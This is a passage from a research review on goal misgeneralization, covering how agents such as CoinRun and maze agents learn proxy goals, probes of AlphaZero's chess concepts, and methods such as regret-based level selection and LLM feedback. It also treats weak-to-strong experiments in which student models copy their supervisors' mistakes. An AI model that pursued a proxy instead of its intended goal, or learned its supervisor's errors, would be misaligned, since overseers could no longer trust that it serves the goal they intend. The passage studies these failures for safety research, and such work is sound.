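The CoinRun and maze tasks involve few human concepts beyond simple objects, whereas chess players have developed a rich vocabulary over centuries. DeepMind's AlphaZero started from random weights, learned chess by playing against itself without any human games, and became stronger than the best human players. Its network proposes moves and estimates the result of the game, and a search procedure uses both to explore possible continuations.

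McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, tested whether this network represents human concepts. They took some from the evaluation function of Stockfish, a conventional chess program, including material (the value of each side's pieces), mobility and king safety. They defined another 116 themselves. For each concept, they fitted linear probes at every layer and at many stages of training, using positions from human games. They scored the numerical concepts with

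r² = 1 − Σ(c − g)² / Σ(c − c̄)²

where c is the concept's value in a test position, g is the probe's prediction and c̄ is the average value. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the probe does no better than always guessing the average.

The team also fitted probes to the raw input and to the untrained network, because a high score would mean little if the concept were already easy to read from the board. Many concepts were hard to read from either and became readable only during training, often after about 32,000 of the million steps. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) report in a longer preprint with the same title that r² for Stockfish's overall score rose above 0.75 after ten layers. A few concepts never became readable, and those with low scores disproportionately concerned pawns.

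These results are evidence that an agent can learn human concepts without human data. But human players developed concepts like material and king safety because they help to win, and AlphaZero was also trained to win, so similar concepts would have helped it too. The results are not evidence that a network would learn a concept that matters to its supervisor but doesn't help it earn reward, such as the coin in CoinRun when the agent can succeed by running to the end of the level.

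The order in which AlphaZero began to use concepts may partly reflect salience. McGrath and colleagues fitted a simple formula that predicted the network's evaluation of a position from six concepts. Material and space had a detectable influence after 2,000 training steps, but king safety, threats and mobility did not until 8,000. Pieces are easy to count from the input, so this could be another case of a network relying first on what is easy to extract. But material is also a good predictor of who will win, so the comparison does not show whether salience or predictivity explains the order.

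Repeated training runs produced similar concepts but sometimes different choices. In the Ruy Lopez chess opening, experts consider two of Black's replies about equally good. Two of four training runs gave the first reply a probability of about 90% and the second less than 5%, while the remaining two strongly preferred the second. Networks with much the same readable concepts can therefore make opposite choices when the reward barely distinguishes between the options. This resembles the maze agents whose colour preferences depended on the random seed. Finding a concept in a network is not enough to predict what the agent will do.

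### What a successful probe does not prove

A probe can read information that the network hardly uses. Probes could read Stockfish's "imbalance" score, which depends on the mix of pieces on each side, from AlphaZero's early layers but not from the last shared layer. The score also had almost no weight in the formula that predicted the network's evaluations. The network may use imbalance in an intermediate calculation and then discard it, or later layers may encode it in a form that a linear probe cannot read. In either case, a supervisor who retrained only the outputs on top of the last shared layer might be unable to use it.

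A probe may also pick up something that only resembles the concept. McGrath's team looked at the positions where their probe for Stockfish's overall score made its largest errors. In 12 of them, the probe gave White a higher score than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen, often in the middle of an exchange. They think AlphaZero's network has to look ahead a little in such positions, whereas Stockfish does this in its search. A designer who replaced Stockfish's score with the probe's output would therefore be using a proxy that is accurate in most positions but badly wrong during queen exchanges.

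A failed probe does not prove that a concept is absent, either. McGrath and colleagues restricted each probe to a small number of activations, so it could miss information spread across the chessboard. A concept such as "threats" also includes a judgment of how serious each threat is. The network might detect the same threats as Stockfish but weigh them differently, which would lower the probe's score.

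Showing that a network uses a concept requires an intervention, but changing one concept on a chessboard usually changes others. For example, if a threatened queen is shielding its king from check, moving the queen to safety exposes the king. Researchers can change the network's activations instead, as they did in CoinRun and the maze, but McGrath and colleagues warn that this may put the network in a state it would never normally reach and make its output incoherent. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) nevertheless reports some success with AlphaZero. Amplifying directions in its activations that corresponded to known concepts shifted its choice of moves towards those concepts.

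Another approach is to train agents whose decisions people can read directly. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (Marton, 2026) trains policies that are decision trees, or sequences of if-then tests, and includes a case study on using them to detect goal misgeneralization. In a small tree, anyone can see how every feature in it affects the agent's action. But trees are poorly suited to complex inputs such as images, which the CoinRun and maze agents receive.

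### Concepts that human players lacked

AlphaZero also seems to have learned concepts that people had not. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for these concepts by comparing the lines of play that AlphaZero's search chose with lines it rejected. If a concept explains the choice, some direction in the network's activations should be consistently stronger along the chosen line, or consistently weaker if the plan is to avoid something. They treated each direction that met this condition as a candidate concept.

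Schut and colleagues then kept a concept only if an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples and apply it to new positions, which eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They also required that activations from AlphaZero's own games describe the concept better than activations from human games did, which removed 27.1% of the rest.

Finally, they tried to teach some of the surviving concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each player attempted a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions and attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. In one puzzle, AlphaZero provokes a small weakness in Black's pawns that allows it to sacrifice its queen for a long-term advantage. Together, the players found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 afterwards. All four improved, and their results rose on 8 of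 the 13 concepts, fell on 2 and stayed the same on 3.

The players' improvement is encouraging, but it does not prove that they learned the specific concepts, because the study had no comparison group and the lesson may only have prompted them to look for more unusual moves. The novelty test is also indirect, because it compares how AlphaZero's network represents two sets of games and cannot measure what human players know.

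Even so, the study suggests that an agent trained from scratch can rely on features that people have no name for. If such a feature became a proxy for the intended goal, a designer would probably not think to test for it. Nobody knows how much of AlphaZero's network consists of such features. McGrath and colleagues broke its activations into components without reference to human concepts, and they could not explain most of the components in the later layers.

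## Attempts to change which goal the agent learns

A designer whose agent learns the wrong goal can strengthen the training signal so that pursuing the proxy loses reward. Most researchers have taken this approach. The designer can also keep the signal and change how easily the network picks up each feature. The salience reading predicts that either approach can work. But almost any account of learning predicts that an agent will give up a goal that loses reward, so only the second approach is a good test of the salience reading.

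### Levels chosen by regret

In CoinRun, it was enough for Langosco and colleagues to displace the coin in 2% of levels, or for Shah and colleagues to spread it over the last 20% of each level. But a designer has to suspect the proxy to know what to move. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied a training method that looks for the useful levels by itself. It relies on regret, the gap between the best return that any policy could get in a level and the return that the agent's policy gets:

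G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

Here π is the agent's policy, θ is the level, V is the expected return under the intended goal, and the maximum is over all policies π′. Ordinary training maximizes the average return over a fixed mix of levels. Minimax regret training adds an adversary, a program that chooses levels to maximize the agent's regret, while the agent learns to minimize that maximum.

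Suppose a maze agent always goes to the corner, and the cheese is somewhere else in 1% of mazes. If reaching the cheese is worth 1, the agent averages 0.99, and ordinary training has little left to improve. The agent's regret is 0 when the cheese is in the corner and 1 otherwise, so the adversary, which maximizes regret, will select only mazes where the cheese is not in the corner. The adversary can find these mazes without information about which proxy the agent has learned, because regret is highest where pursuing that proxy loses the most reward.

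An adversary that chose levels with low returns would be less useful, because it could fill training with mazes that have no route to the cheese. Every policy gets zero return in such a maze and none could do better, so its regret is also zero.

Abdel Sadek's team proved that minimax regret rules out goal misgeneralization in principle. An agent that sees the whole level could act optimally in each one, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. If training brings worst-case regret within ε of zero, the agent falls at most ε short of the optimal expected return on any mix of levels, including the one it meets in deployment. This holds regardless of the share of distinguishing levels in the original mix. The result requires that the adversary choosing the training levels can use any level and measures regret accurately.

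In the experiments, the adversary stored levels with high estimated regret and trained the agent on them repeatedly. A more flexible version, ACCEL, also made small random edits to the stored levels. To estimate regret, the researchers needed the best possible return in each level. They used either the highest return the agent had achieved there or the true maximum, which they calculated with an algorithm that solves the maze.

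In the corner task, every regret-based method succeeded with 1% distinguishing levels, and some with fewer, whereas ordinary training had needed about 10%. When ACCEL used the true maximum, it succeeded in all three tasks at every nonzero share the team tried, down to 0.001%.

The main exception was Keys and Chests, where ACCEL did worse than ordinary training when it had to estimate the maximum return from the agent's own record. Chests are scarce in this game's distinguishing levels, so the agent rarely gets a high return there by chance. Its best result so far then understates the maximum, which makes the estimated regret too low in those levels. The methods also had trouble when the original mix contained no distinguishing levels. ACCEL could still succeed if its edits could create such levels, but then the designer supplies the missing levels through the choice of edits.

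These results suggest that the agent can still learn the intended goal despite its bias towards the corner, but that the bias determines how much contrary evidence it needs. Only the choice of levels changed, while the network and the reward stayed the same. Similarly, in the linear example, a larger share of contrary cases sped up the slow correction. The results do not favour salience over simplicity or density as an explanation, since a designer could overcome any of these biases in the same way.

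A second object in the maze can also strengthen the signal. Brown and Young trained some of their agents with a distractor that earned no reward, and their model has a formula for its effect. Let Πg, Πd and Π₀ be the probabilities that the agent reaches the goal, the distractor or neither. Training moves the numbers that represent the agent's preferences in the direction

(1 − Πg) Sᵀφg − Πd Sᵀφd

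where φg and φd list the features of the two objects and S is the saliency matrix. Suppose the goal is a red cross and the distractor is a red ring, and ignore any effects of one feature on another. Red belongs to both objects, so the preference for red grows in proportion to 1 − Πg − Πd, which is simply Π₀. The preference for crosses grows in proportion to 1 − Πg. Once the agent always reaches one object or the other, Π₀ is zero and red gains nothing more, however salient it is. The preference for crosses can keep growing as long as the agent sometimes goes to the ring.

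All of this depends on the reward being correct. Suppose a supervisor mistakenly rewards the agent for reaching the corner in some mazes where the cheese is elsewhere. By that reward, an agent that goes to the cheese has high regret in those mazes, so the adversary would choose them and train the agent on the supervisor's mistakes. A method that helps when the reward fits more than one goal could therefore amplify errors in the reward.

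### Two candidate rewards for CoinRun

Armstrong and colleagues tried to correct the CoinRun agent without any reward from levels with displaced coins. Their method, the Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation or ACE, works as follows:

1. The agent trains in ordinary levels and collects examples of situations that did and did not bring a reward. Each example contains the last two images and a grey bar that encodes the agent's action.
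2. The agent moves mostly to the right through 50 levels with randomly placed coins. It stores the first 50 steps of each and receives no reward information.
3. ACE compares the new images with the old ones and produces two candidate reward functions that both fit the known rewards. In CoinRun, one corresponded to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin.
4. A person looks at one high-scoring image for each candidate and picks the right one. Alternatively, a "prudent" agent skips this step and maximizes the average of the two.
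5. The agent trains for another 100,000 steps in levels with displaced coins, using the chosen function as its reward.

| Agent | Levels in which it collected the coin |
|---|---|
| Baseline that keeps moving right | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| Prudent ACE agent | 65.42% |
| ACE agent after a person's choice | 71.70% |

Unlike the standard agent, the ACE agent also turned back for a coin it had passed. The scores alone are less conclusive, because the ACE agents had practised in levels with displaced coins and the standard agent had not. Armstrong's team also did not train an agent on the true reward in those levels, so it is unclear how close 71.70% is to the best achievable score.

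ACE is proprietary, and the paper does not explain how it makes the two candidates differ. Related methods train several models on the same labels and penalize them for agreeing on unlabelled data. If one model relies on the end of the level, the penalty pushes another to rely on something else. ACE's success suggests that a method that searches for more than one explanation can learn about the coin from the original rewards, as gradient starvation would predict. But ACE's models separate rewarded images from unrewarded ones, while a policy chooses moves, so the result does not prove that starvation caused the policy's behaviour.

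The method still needs levels in which the candidate goals lead to different behaviour, although those levels don't need rewards. If the coin were always beside the wall, the two candidates would agree in every level and could not be told apart. The method also needs a way to choose between them. A person can supply the one bit of information that the reward left out, provided that the intended goal is among the candidates and the images make the difference clear. If an agent follows brightness in a single colour channel, as many of the maze agents seemed to, a person might not notice what distinguishes the two images. Averaging the candidates removes the need to choose, but an agent that averages two conflicting goals has to compromise between them.

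### A language model as judge in the maze

A pretrained model can instead supply the missing information. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (Nait El Barj and Sautory, 2024) used GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI language model, to correct Maze agents. During training, the cheese appeared in a region around the upper right corner, and the researchers tested region sizes from 1 to 10. They trained one agent for 75 million steps on the game's own reward. They paused another agent's training after 50 million steps, showed GPT-4 examples of its routes, and asked how the training might fail to generalize. In 80% of queries, GPT-4 pointed out that the agent could not tell the cheese from its location.

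The researchers then ran the second agent in mazes with the cheese placed anywhere and formed 1,800 pairs of its routes. GPT-4 read each pair as text and chose the route it preferred. It tended to favour whichever route came second, so they asked about every pair in both orders and averaged the answers. They used these answers to train a reward model, which scores each step of a route. If two routes have total scores R₁ and R₂, the model predicts that GPT-4 will prefer the first with probability

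P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

The agent finished its training in the original mazes, using these scores instead of the game's reward. In tests with the cheese placed anywhere in the maze, it earned more than the first agent for seven of the ten region sizes and about the same for the other three. The gain was largest at size 4, and there was none at size 1, where the cheese had always been in the same corner square.

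The failure at size 1 shows why a better reward function may not be enough. Even if the reward model had learned to value the cheese, the agent used it only in mazes where going to the corner meant going to the cheese. For regions smaller than 4, when the researchers gave the two rewards equal weight, the agent did no better than with the game's reward alone. They suggest the reward model's mild, infrequent penalties had little effect compared with the original reward.

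GPT-4 also had information that the game's reward lacked, because the prompts said that the mouse's goal was to reach the cheese and marked the cheese with its own number on the map. The routes it compared came from distinguishing mazes, so its comparisons added labels for the cases that the original training left out. A short program with access to the same maps could have provided similar labels. The agent's network still started from random weights, so the experiment changed the signal but not the features that pretraining might have made salient. Nait El Barj and Sautory suggest that low salience of the cheese is one possible reason why agents learn a location, but also that location may be simpler to learn or easier to read from the input. Their experiment cannot separate these explanations.

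The experiment is more informative about fallible supervision. GPT-4 judged correctly whether a route reached the cheese in 77% of 100 cases, compared with about 50% for guessing, and could solve only 10% of the mazes itself. Its supervision still improved the agent's goal in most settings. But the researchers appear to have trained only one agent of each kind per region size, so the differences between sizes could partly be chance. They also tested no pretrained agent, so the experiment can't show whether pretraining makes such supervision more effective.

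*Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a method that replaces the environment's reward with a score from CLIP, a model trained on images and captions. The score measures how well the scene matches a short description of the task. Larger CLIP models gave better rewards, and some tasks with a simulated humanoid worked only with the largest public version. These results show how pretraining can help a supervisor recognize a goal, but they do not test what an agent would do with an ambiguous reward, because the description states the goal.

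### Asking a mentor for help

Trinh and Nguyen left the CoinRun agent's training unchanged and let it ask for help in the test levels. Whenever it asked, a second agent, trained with displaced coins, chose its next move. The researchers tried five measures of the agent's uncertainty, such as the probability of its most likely move, to decide when it should ask. They also varied how often it asked, and ran each experiment on 1,000 levels. The agent collected more coins with each of the five measures than without help, but it did significantly better when it asked at random moments than with any of the measures.

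The agent mostly asked for help at the wrong time. It rarely asked when it encountered a displaced coin, and asked most often after it had reached the wall and the level had not ended. The team also used an anomaly detector that flagged unusual game images or unusual activations in the agent's network. The detector worked better than the measures of uncertainty, but only about as well as asking at random.

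To find out how much better the timing could be, the researchers trained two more networks on the test levels to decide when the mentor should take over. Both did far better than every other method. One received the game's images and called the mentor 11.4% of the time when a coin was present and never when it was absent. The other received only the agent's own features, from the next-to-last layer of its policy network. It learned to call the mentor near ledges, where coins often lay, and did so 6.1% of the time when a coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent.

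This contrast is the main evidence for their suggestion that the agent does not represent the coin. It is suggestive, but the second network may have ignored a faint trace of the coin because ledges were a good enough guide, or an earlier layer could contain a coin detector like the one other researchers found in a different CoinRun agent.

If the suggestion is right, low salience also makes the error harder to detect. When an agent's features do not represent the coin, moving the coin should not make the agent less certain, so it will not ask for help until something its features do represent changes. Asking for help also does not change the agent's goal, since the extra coins come from a mentor that already has the intended goal.

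### Pretrained encoders and robot shortcuts

No published experiment appears to have given a CoinRun or Maze agent a pretrained image encoder while keeping everything else the same, including the reward. Like enlarging the coin, this would help separate salience from simplicity, because an encoder that already represents coins should change the agent's goal only if coins are hard for a new network to pick out. The control agent would need a randomly initialized encoder of the same architecture, since using a larger or different network could itself change the agent's goal.

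The closest results come from other tasks. *Compositional Learning of Visually-Grounded Concepts Using Reinforcement* (2023) reports that agents following written instructions learned 1.3 times faster when CLIP's pretrained text encoder replaced a simple code for each word. Pretraining can change how quickly an agent learns, and learning speed is close to the psychological definition of salience. But the encoder processed the instructions, not the images, and the experiment didn't test which of two goals the agent preferred.

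Studies of robot policies come closer to testing preferences. A vision-language-action model starts from a network pretrained on images and text, and learns to control a robot by imitating demonstrations. If each scene in the demonstrations goes with only one instruction, the policy can succeed without using the instruction. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) reports that two such policies still succeeded in 69.1% and 51.7% of simulated tasks when the researchers removed the instructions. Success without instructions was lower in a set of tasks that all used the same scene. *LangForce* (2026) describes the same kind of shortcut in data where the scene nearly determines the goal. Pretraining on human data therefore does not ensure that a policy will use a human concept when a visual cue is enough to complete the task.

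The choice of pretrained network that the policy starts from does seem to matter. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, trained several policies on the same two simulated tasks, each filmed from its own camera angle. They then swapped the angles, so that the instruction called for one task and the view suggested the other. A policy took the shortcut if it attempted the task that matched the view. The table gives averages over three seeds for the largest difference in angle, before and after a treatment the researchers call task scrubbing.

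| Policy | Took the shortcut: before | After | Completed the instructed task: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 0% | 0% | 10% | 73% |
| SmolVLA-VLM | 17% | 0% | 4% | 64% |
| SmolVLA-V1 | 45% | 0% | 4% | 64% |
| MiniVLA | 100% | 0% | 0% | 26% |
| π₀ | 99% | 0% | 0% | 48% |
| π₀.₅ | 100% | 28% | 0% | 28% |

Before scrubbing, shortcut rates differed widely among policies trained on the same demonstrations. A low rate does not mean that a policy had learned the intended goal. SmolVLA never took the shortcut, but it completed the instructed task only 10% of the time. General ability did not prevent the shortcut either. The most capable vision-language model that Gerigk and colleagues tried as a starting point produced a policy with a low success rate and a high shortcut rate.

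Pretraining on robot actions also mattered. SmolVLA-VLM has the same pretrained vision-language network as SmolVLA, but its action-producing part starts from random weights. In a second simulator, where the background colour indicated the task, SmolVLA-VLM took the shortcut every time and SmolVLA never did, but SmolVLA still completed the instructed task in only 5% of the swapped cases. Every policy started with a pretrained vision-language network, so the experiments cannot show what would happen without any pretraining.

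Task scrubbing is a more direct attempt to change what is salient. During training, an extra classifier learns to use the policy's image features to predict which task the policy is performing, while those features are adjusted to make the classifier fail. Each keeps adapting to the other, so the visual cue for the task keeps changing form while the instruction stays the same. A linear probe could still read the task from the image features after training, but during training this cue had been a less stable guide than the instruction.

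This result matches the salience prediction most closely. Most policies stopped taking the shortcut even though the demonstrations stayed the same. The view and the instruction still agreed in every demonstration, so a stronger signal from the data cannot explain the change. However, one of the three π₀.₅ runs kept a shortcut rate of about 90%, and that policy's average success on ordinary cases fell from 66% to 45%.

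The evidence is indirect for agents trained from scratch, because these policies learned from demonstrations rather than reward and always received an instruction that named the right task. The CoinRun agent gets no instruction, so weakening its reliance on the wall could lead it to the coin or to some other proxy. Scrubbing also needs task labels, and Gerigk's team chose its strength for each policy partly by how well it worked in the swapped cases. The equivalent in CoinRun would be to label how close each image is to the end of the level and make that information harder to read. A designer who already suspected the wall could move the coin instead, if the training levels allowed it.

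## Weak-to-strong experiments with more and less pretraining

Most of the methods for changing an agent's goal relied on correct rewards or demonstrations. When the supervisor makes mistakes, a bias towards the intended concept has to outweigh the labels that contradict it. Burns and colleagues designed the experiment that most later studies of this problem have followed. They used language models as both supervisor and learner, on tasks with known correct answers.

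### Three models for each task

For each task, they fine-tuned (trained further) three pretrained models. The weak supervisor was a small model that learned from true labels and then labelled a new set of examples. The student was a larger model that learned from the supervisor's labels. The ceiling was another copy of the larger model, which learned from true labels. The performance gap recovered, or PGR, shows where the student falls between the other two:

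PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%, the PGR is 50%. A student that imitates its supervisor perfectly, mistakes included, has a PGR of zero.

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest pretrained with about ten million times as much compute as the smallest. The tasks were chess puzzles, 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions, and predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people preferred. A model trained for the last task is called a reward model, and developers use its scores to train chatbots.

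| Task | PGR with ordinary training | Effect of a larger student |
|---|---|---|
| Language questions | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | PGR rises |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, above 40% when the two models are close in size | PGR falls |
| ChatGPT preferences | About 10%, almost never above 20% | No clear improvement |

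The students copied some of their supervisors' mistakes. They agreed with the supervisor more often than the supervisor was right, which could not happen if they always gave the correct answer. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. Even so, larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones.

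Burns's team also tried replacing part of each weak label with the student's own current answer, rounded to yes or no. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this "confidence loss" raised the median PGR on language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%. Because the method gives more weight to the student's existing tendencies and less to the labels, it helps when those tendencies are good, but it would presumably also entrench a student's preference for a proxy.

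A positive PGR does not prove that the weak labels taught the student anything. *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024) argues that weak-to-strong generalization has occurred only if the student also outperforms the same strong model without weak supervision. In the chess experiments, the models had seen chess games in pretraining, and some students with much weaker supervisors solved fewer puzzles than the same model did without fine-tuning. The weak supervision had made the model worse, even where the student still beat its supervisor.

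### Making the concept or the mistakes easier to learn

If salience explains these results, making the task more salient to the student should raise its PGR. Burns and colleagues tested this on the ChatGPT preferences, where ordinary training had worked worst. They first trained the models to predict the text of the conversations, without showing them which answers people preferred, and then trained them on the weak labels. PGR rose by about 10 to 20 percentage points, even though the ceiling model had the same extra training. However, some of the answers may have come from people or stronger models, so the text could have taught the student what a good answer looks like.

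They also used linear probes to measure how easily the correct answer could be read from the network's final activations. The figures are averages over several of the language tasks:

| Training of the network | Training of the output | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | Linear probe on true labels | 72% |
| Fine-tuning on weak labels | Linear probe on true labels | 78% |
| Fine-tuning on true labels | Same fine-tuning | 82% |

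Fine-tuning on flawed labels closed six points of the ten-point gap between the pretrained network's probe and full fine-tuning on true labels. The weak labels therefore made the true concept easier to read, as expected if they elicit something the network had already partly learned. But the probes needed true labels, which a weak supervisor could not provide. The salience reading also concerns how easy the true concept is to learn compared with the supervisor's mistakes. The experiment measured only the true concept, and a network could represent both well.

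Burns's team also made it much easier for the student to imitate the supervisor, by adding a sentence to every question that stated the supervisor's answer. The student could then match the labels by repeating that answer. The average PGR fell from around 20% to 0.2%, and with the confidence loss it fell from around 80% to 4.6%. The students' pretraining and the accuracy of the labels were unchanged. This resembles the image experiments in which researchers enlarged one shape and networks came to rely on it. The result is the clearest evidence in the paper that ease of learning affects which of two rules a student adopts.

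The type of mistake also matters. Burns and colleagues made several sets of labels with the same error rate. Students' accuracy often kept improving throughout training when the flipped labels were chosen at random, but students learned the errors much faster when the labels of the longest questions were flipped. Those errors follow a simple rule, "give the wrong answer to long questions", whereas random errors have no pattern to learn. Knowing a supervisor's accuracy therefore doesn't help much in predicting how well its student will generalize, unless we also know how predictable the supervisor's mistakes are to that student.

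### Two reasons for caution

Burns and colleagues describe two ways their experiments differ from supervising future models that exceed human abilities. The first, which they call "pretraining leakage", is that the models had probably seen many of the tasks in some form during pretraining, in text written by people who could do them. A model that developed an ability through reinforcement learning would have had no such examples.

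They call the other difference "imitation saliency". A future model trained on human text may be very good at predicting what people will say, including their mistakes. The students in these experiments had no comparable practice at predicting the mistakes of smaller language models, so imitating those mistakes may have been unusually hard for them.

An agent that learns without human data may lack the human concept its supervisor has in mind, which would make it harder to learn the intended goal. But it may also lack a ready-made model of human error, which would make it less likely to copy its supervisor's mistakes. People who argue that such agents will learn the wrong goal usually mention only the missing concepts. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) offers some theoretical support for the idea that lacking a model of human error can help. In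 its model, a student picks up less of its teacher's dependence on misleading group features when the two networks represent those features differently.

Burns's team addressed pretraining leakage with a small image experiment. The supervisor was AlexNet, an older image classifier with 56.6% accuracy. The student was a linear classifier on top of DINO, a frozen network pretrained on images without labels. The student reached 64.2% accuracy when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when trained on true labels, so the PGR was 7.6/18.3, or about 42%. With a smaller DINO network, the PGR was 58% and the accuracy with true labels was 63.7%.

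So a student can outperform its supervisor without having seen human labels in pretraining. This weakens the claim that human data itself is what makes a concept easy to elicit. AlphaZero's network also learned to represent human chess concepts without training on human games. But DINO had been pretrained on images for a long time, and the experiment did not include an untrained network with the same architecture. The experiment therefore shows that unlabelled pretraining can be enough, but not how much of the gain came from pretraining.

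### Salience as a prior

The research group EleutherAI suggests another way to think about salience, as a Bayesian prior. A prior is a learner's degree of belief in each hypothesis before it sees the data, which it then multiplies by how well that hypothesis predicts the data. Weak labels fit the supervisor's flawed rule better than the truth, so a student that learns the truth anyway must have had a stronger prior for it.

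A made-up example shows how strong this prior has to be. Suppose that a student sees 100 weak labels. A proxy matches 95 of them, and the true concept matches 90. Suppose also that each hypothesis expects any given label to agree with it 90% of the time. The probability of the labels under a hypothesis that matches m of them is

0.9^m × 0.1^(100 − m)

The proxy has five more matches and five fewer mismatches, so the labels favour it by a factor of

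(0.9/0.1)^5 = 9^5 = 59,049

The student will favour the true concept only if its prior favoured that concept by more than about 59,000 to 1. With 200 labels and the same rates of agreement, the required ratio rises to 9^10, or about 3.5 billion, to 1. More labels from the same supervisor therefore make the problem worse, which fits the finding that students often did best partway through training. In CoinRun with a fixed coin, the ratio stays at 1 to 1 however many levels the agent plays, so even a slight prior preference decides the outcome.

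The required prior also depends on how much weight the student gives the labels. If both hypotheses predicted only 60% agreement, the factor for 100 labels would be 1.5^5, or about 7.6. Treating the labels as unreliable can therefore favor the true concept as much as a far stronger prior would. But fine-tuning is not exact Bayesian reasoning, and researchers cannot read a network's prior directly. Unless they measure it independently, calling salience a prior is as circular as inferring salience from what the agent pursued.

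EleutherAI tried to use the idea. Its team trained a model with 8 billion parameters on labels from one with 0.5 billion, and found positive PGR on all 21 language datasets that were hard enough to be informative. They then tried to give the strong model's prior more influence. In one method, they trained a fresh copy of the strong model on the answers of the first trained copy. In others, they fitted heavily constrained probes to the strong model's activations and used them to predict answers, replace labels or discard suspicious labels.

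None of these methods consistently improved on ordinary weak-to-strong training, and the probes did worse on many datasets. EleutherAI suggests that ordinary training may already elicit nearly everything the strong model has learned about these tasks. Alternatively, what a simple probe can read from the activations may not reliably predict what fine-tuning will favour. The confidence loss did better than ordinary training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.135). Based on Burns's results, we would expect only a small effect in models of this size.

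### The same model at different stages of pretraining

These students were all fully pretrained. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead compared checkpoints, which are copies of the same model saved at different stages of pretraining. They used 154 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, two openly available language models with about 7 billion parameters. Models with about 1 billion parameters supervised them. The task was to predict which of two answers was more helpful or more harmless, with 4,000 examples of weak supervision for each.

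Early checkpoints, roughly the first 15 for Pythia, did not outperform their supervisors. Accuracy then rose past the supervisor's and eventually levelled off, though it still fluctuated. The pattern was similar in both model families and both tasks. The curves average five random seeds.

Yao and colleagues also fitted linear probes to the checkpoints' final layers. They compared how well probe accuracy and evaluation loss, a measure of the model's prediction error, explained the students' results across the first 50 checkpoints. The table gives the share of variation (R²) each explains.

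| Model and task | Linear probe | Evaluation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, harmlessness | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| Pythia, helpfulness | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| OLMo, harmlessness | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| OLMo, helpfulness | 0.44 | 0.45 |

The probe was the better guide in three of the four cases. This matches the fourth step of the salience argument, which predicts that weak labels become better at eliciting a concept as pretraining makes it easier to read. The experiment is also the most direct comparison so far of learners with more and less pretraining, because the architecture stayed the same.

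However, many things improve together early in pretraining, so the correlation does not prove that readable concepts caused the students' success. A large model that has barely begun pretraining may also be less capable than a small model that has finished, which would be a simpler explanation for the early failures. The plots compare each student with its supervisor, not with the same checkpoint trained on true labels. If an early checkpoint would have failed with true labels too, its failure does not show whether it tends to learn the supervisor's mistakes rather than the truth. A checkpoint that learned well from true labels but copied the mistakes in weak ones would be much better evidence for the salience reading.

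### A theorem about random starting weights

Yao and colleagues also prove, in a simplified model, that pretraining can determine whether the student succeeds. An input x is a list of d random numbers. The true label is f(v\*·x), where v\* is a hidden direction of length 1 and f is a fixed nonlinear function. The supervisor uses the same function with a partly wrong direction, v_weak. The student uses the supervisor's labels to adjust its own direction, w, and has to find v\*.

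The theorem concerns tasks where the first and second derivatives of f average to zero, so the label has no overall linear or quadratic trend for the student to follow. In d dimensions, a random direction typically overlaps with v\* by only about 1/√d, or 0.01 when d is 10,000. Adapting an earlier result, Yao and colleagues show that if the number of training examples is proportional to d, a student with a random start makes essentially no progress when d is large, even if all its labels are correct.

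They model pretraining as principal component analysis, a method that finds the direction in which unlabelled data vary most. If the data vary unusually strongly along a direction close to v\*, this gives the student a good starting point. Within some region around v\*, the average gradient ∇L on the weak labels satisfies

∇L(w) · (w − v\*) ≥ μr² − φr

where r is the distance between w and v\*, μ measures how strongly the true task pulls the student towards v\*, and φ limits how far the supervisor's errors can shift the gradient. As long as r is greater than φ/μ, each step moves the student towards the truth on average. Closer than that, the supervisor's errors can cancel the pull. The student therefore improves at first and then stops short of the right answer.

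For the student to start in this region and stay there, the proof needs four further conditions:

- the unlabelled data must contain a direction strong enough to detect,
- that direction must be close enough to v\*,
- the supervisor's bias must be small enough,
- the training steps must be small.

For three example functions, the region that Yao and colleagues can guarantee extends only 0.6 to 6.1 degrees from v\*, although their simulations suggest that the actual region may extend to about 50 degrees.

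The theorem guarantees that the student ends up closer to the truth than its supervisor only when the supervisor is outside the region. The supervisor fits its own labels perfectly, so the gradient at v_weak is zero. If v_weak lies inside the region, the inequality then implies that its squared distance from the truth is at most φ²/μ². The bound on the student's squared distance tends towards at least 2φ²/μ², so it cannot show that the student is closer.

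For goal misgeneralization, the more important limitation is that the randomly initialized student learns nothing. CoinRun agents also start from random weights, but they learn to play. The theorem therefore describes a failure to acquire skill, not competent pursuit of the wrong goal. It cannot apply to the whole of a task that a from-scratch agent has mastered, because it implies that the agent would never have mastered it.

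The theorem might still apply to one part of such a task. Suppose the intended concept has no easy signal to learn from, but a proxy has a simple linear trend. We would expect a randomly initialized student to learn the proxy and never the concept, while good pretraining could make the concept learnable. This would be much closer to the salience argument. But the proof doesn't cover this case, because its model has only one hidden direction and therefore no proxy for the student to learn instead.

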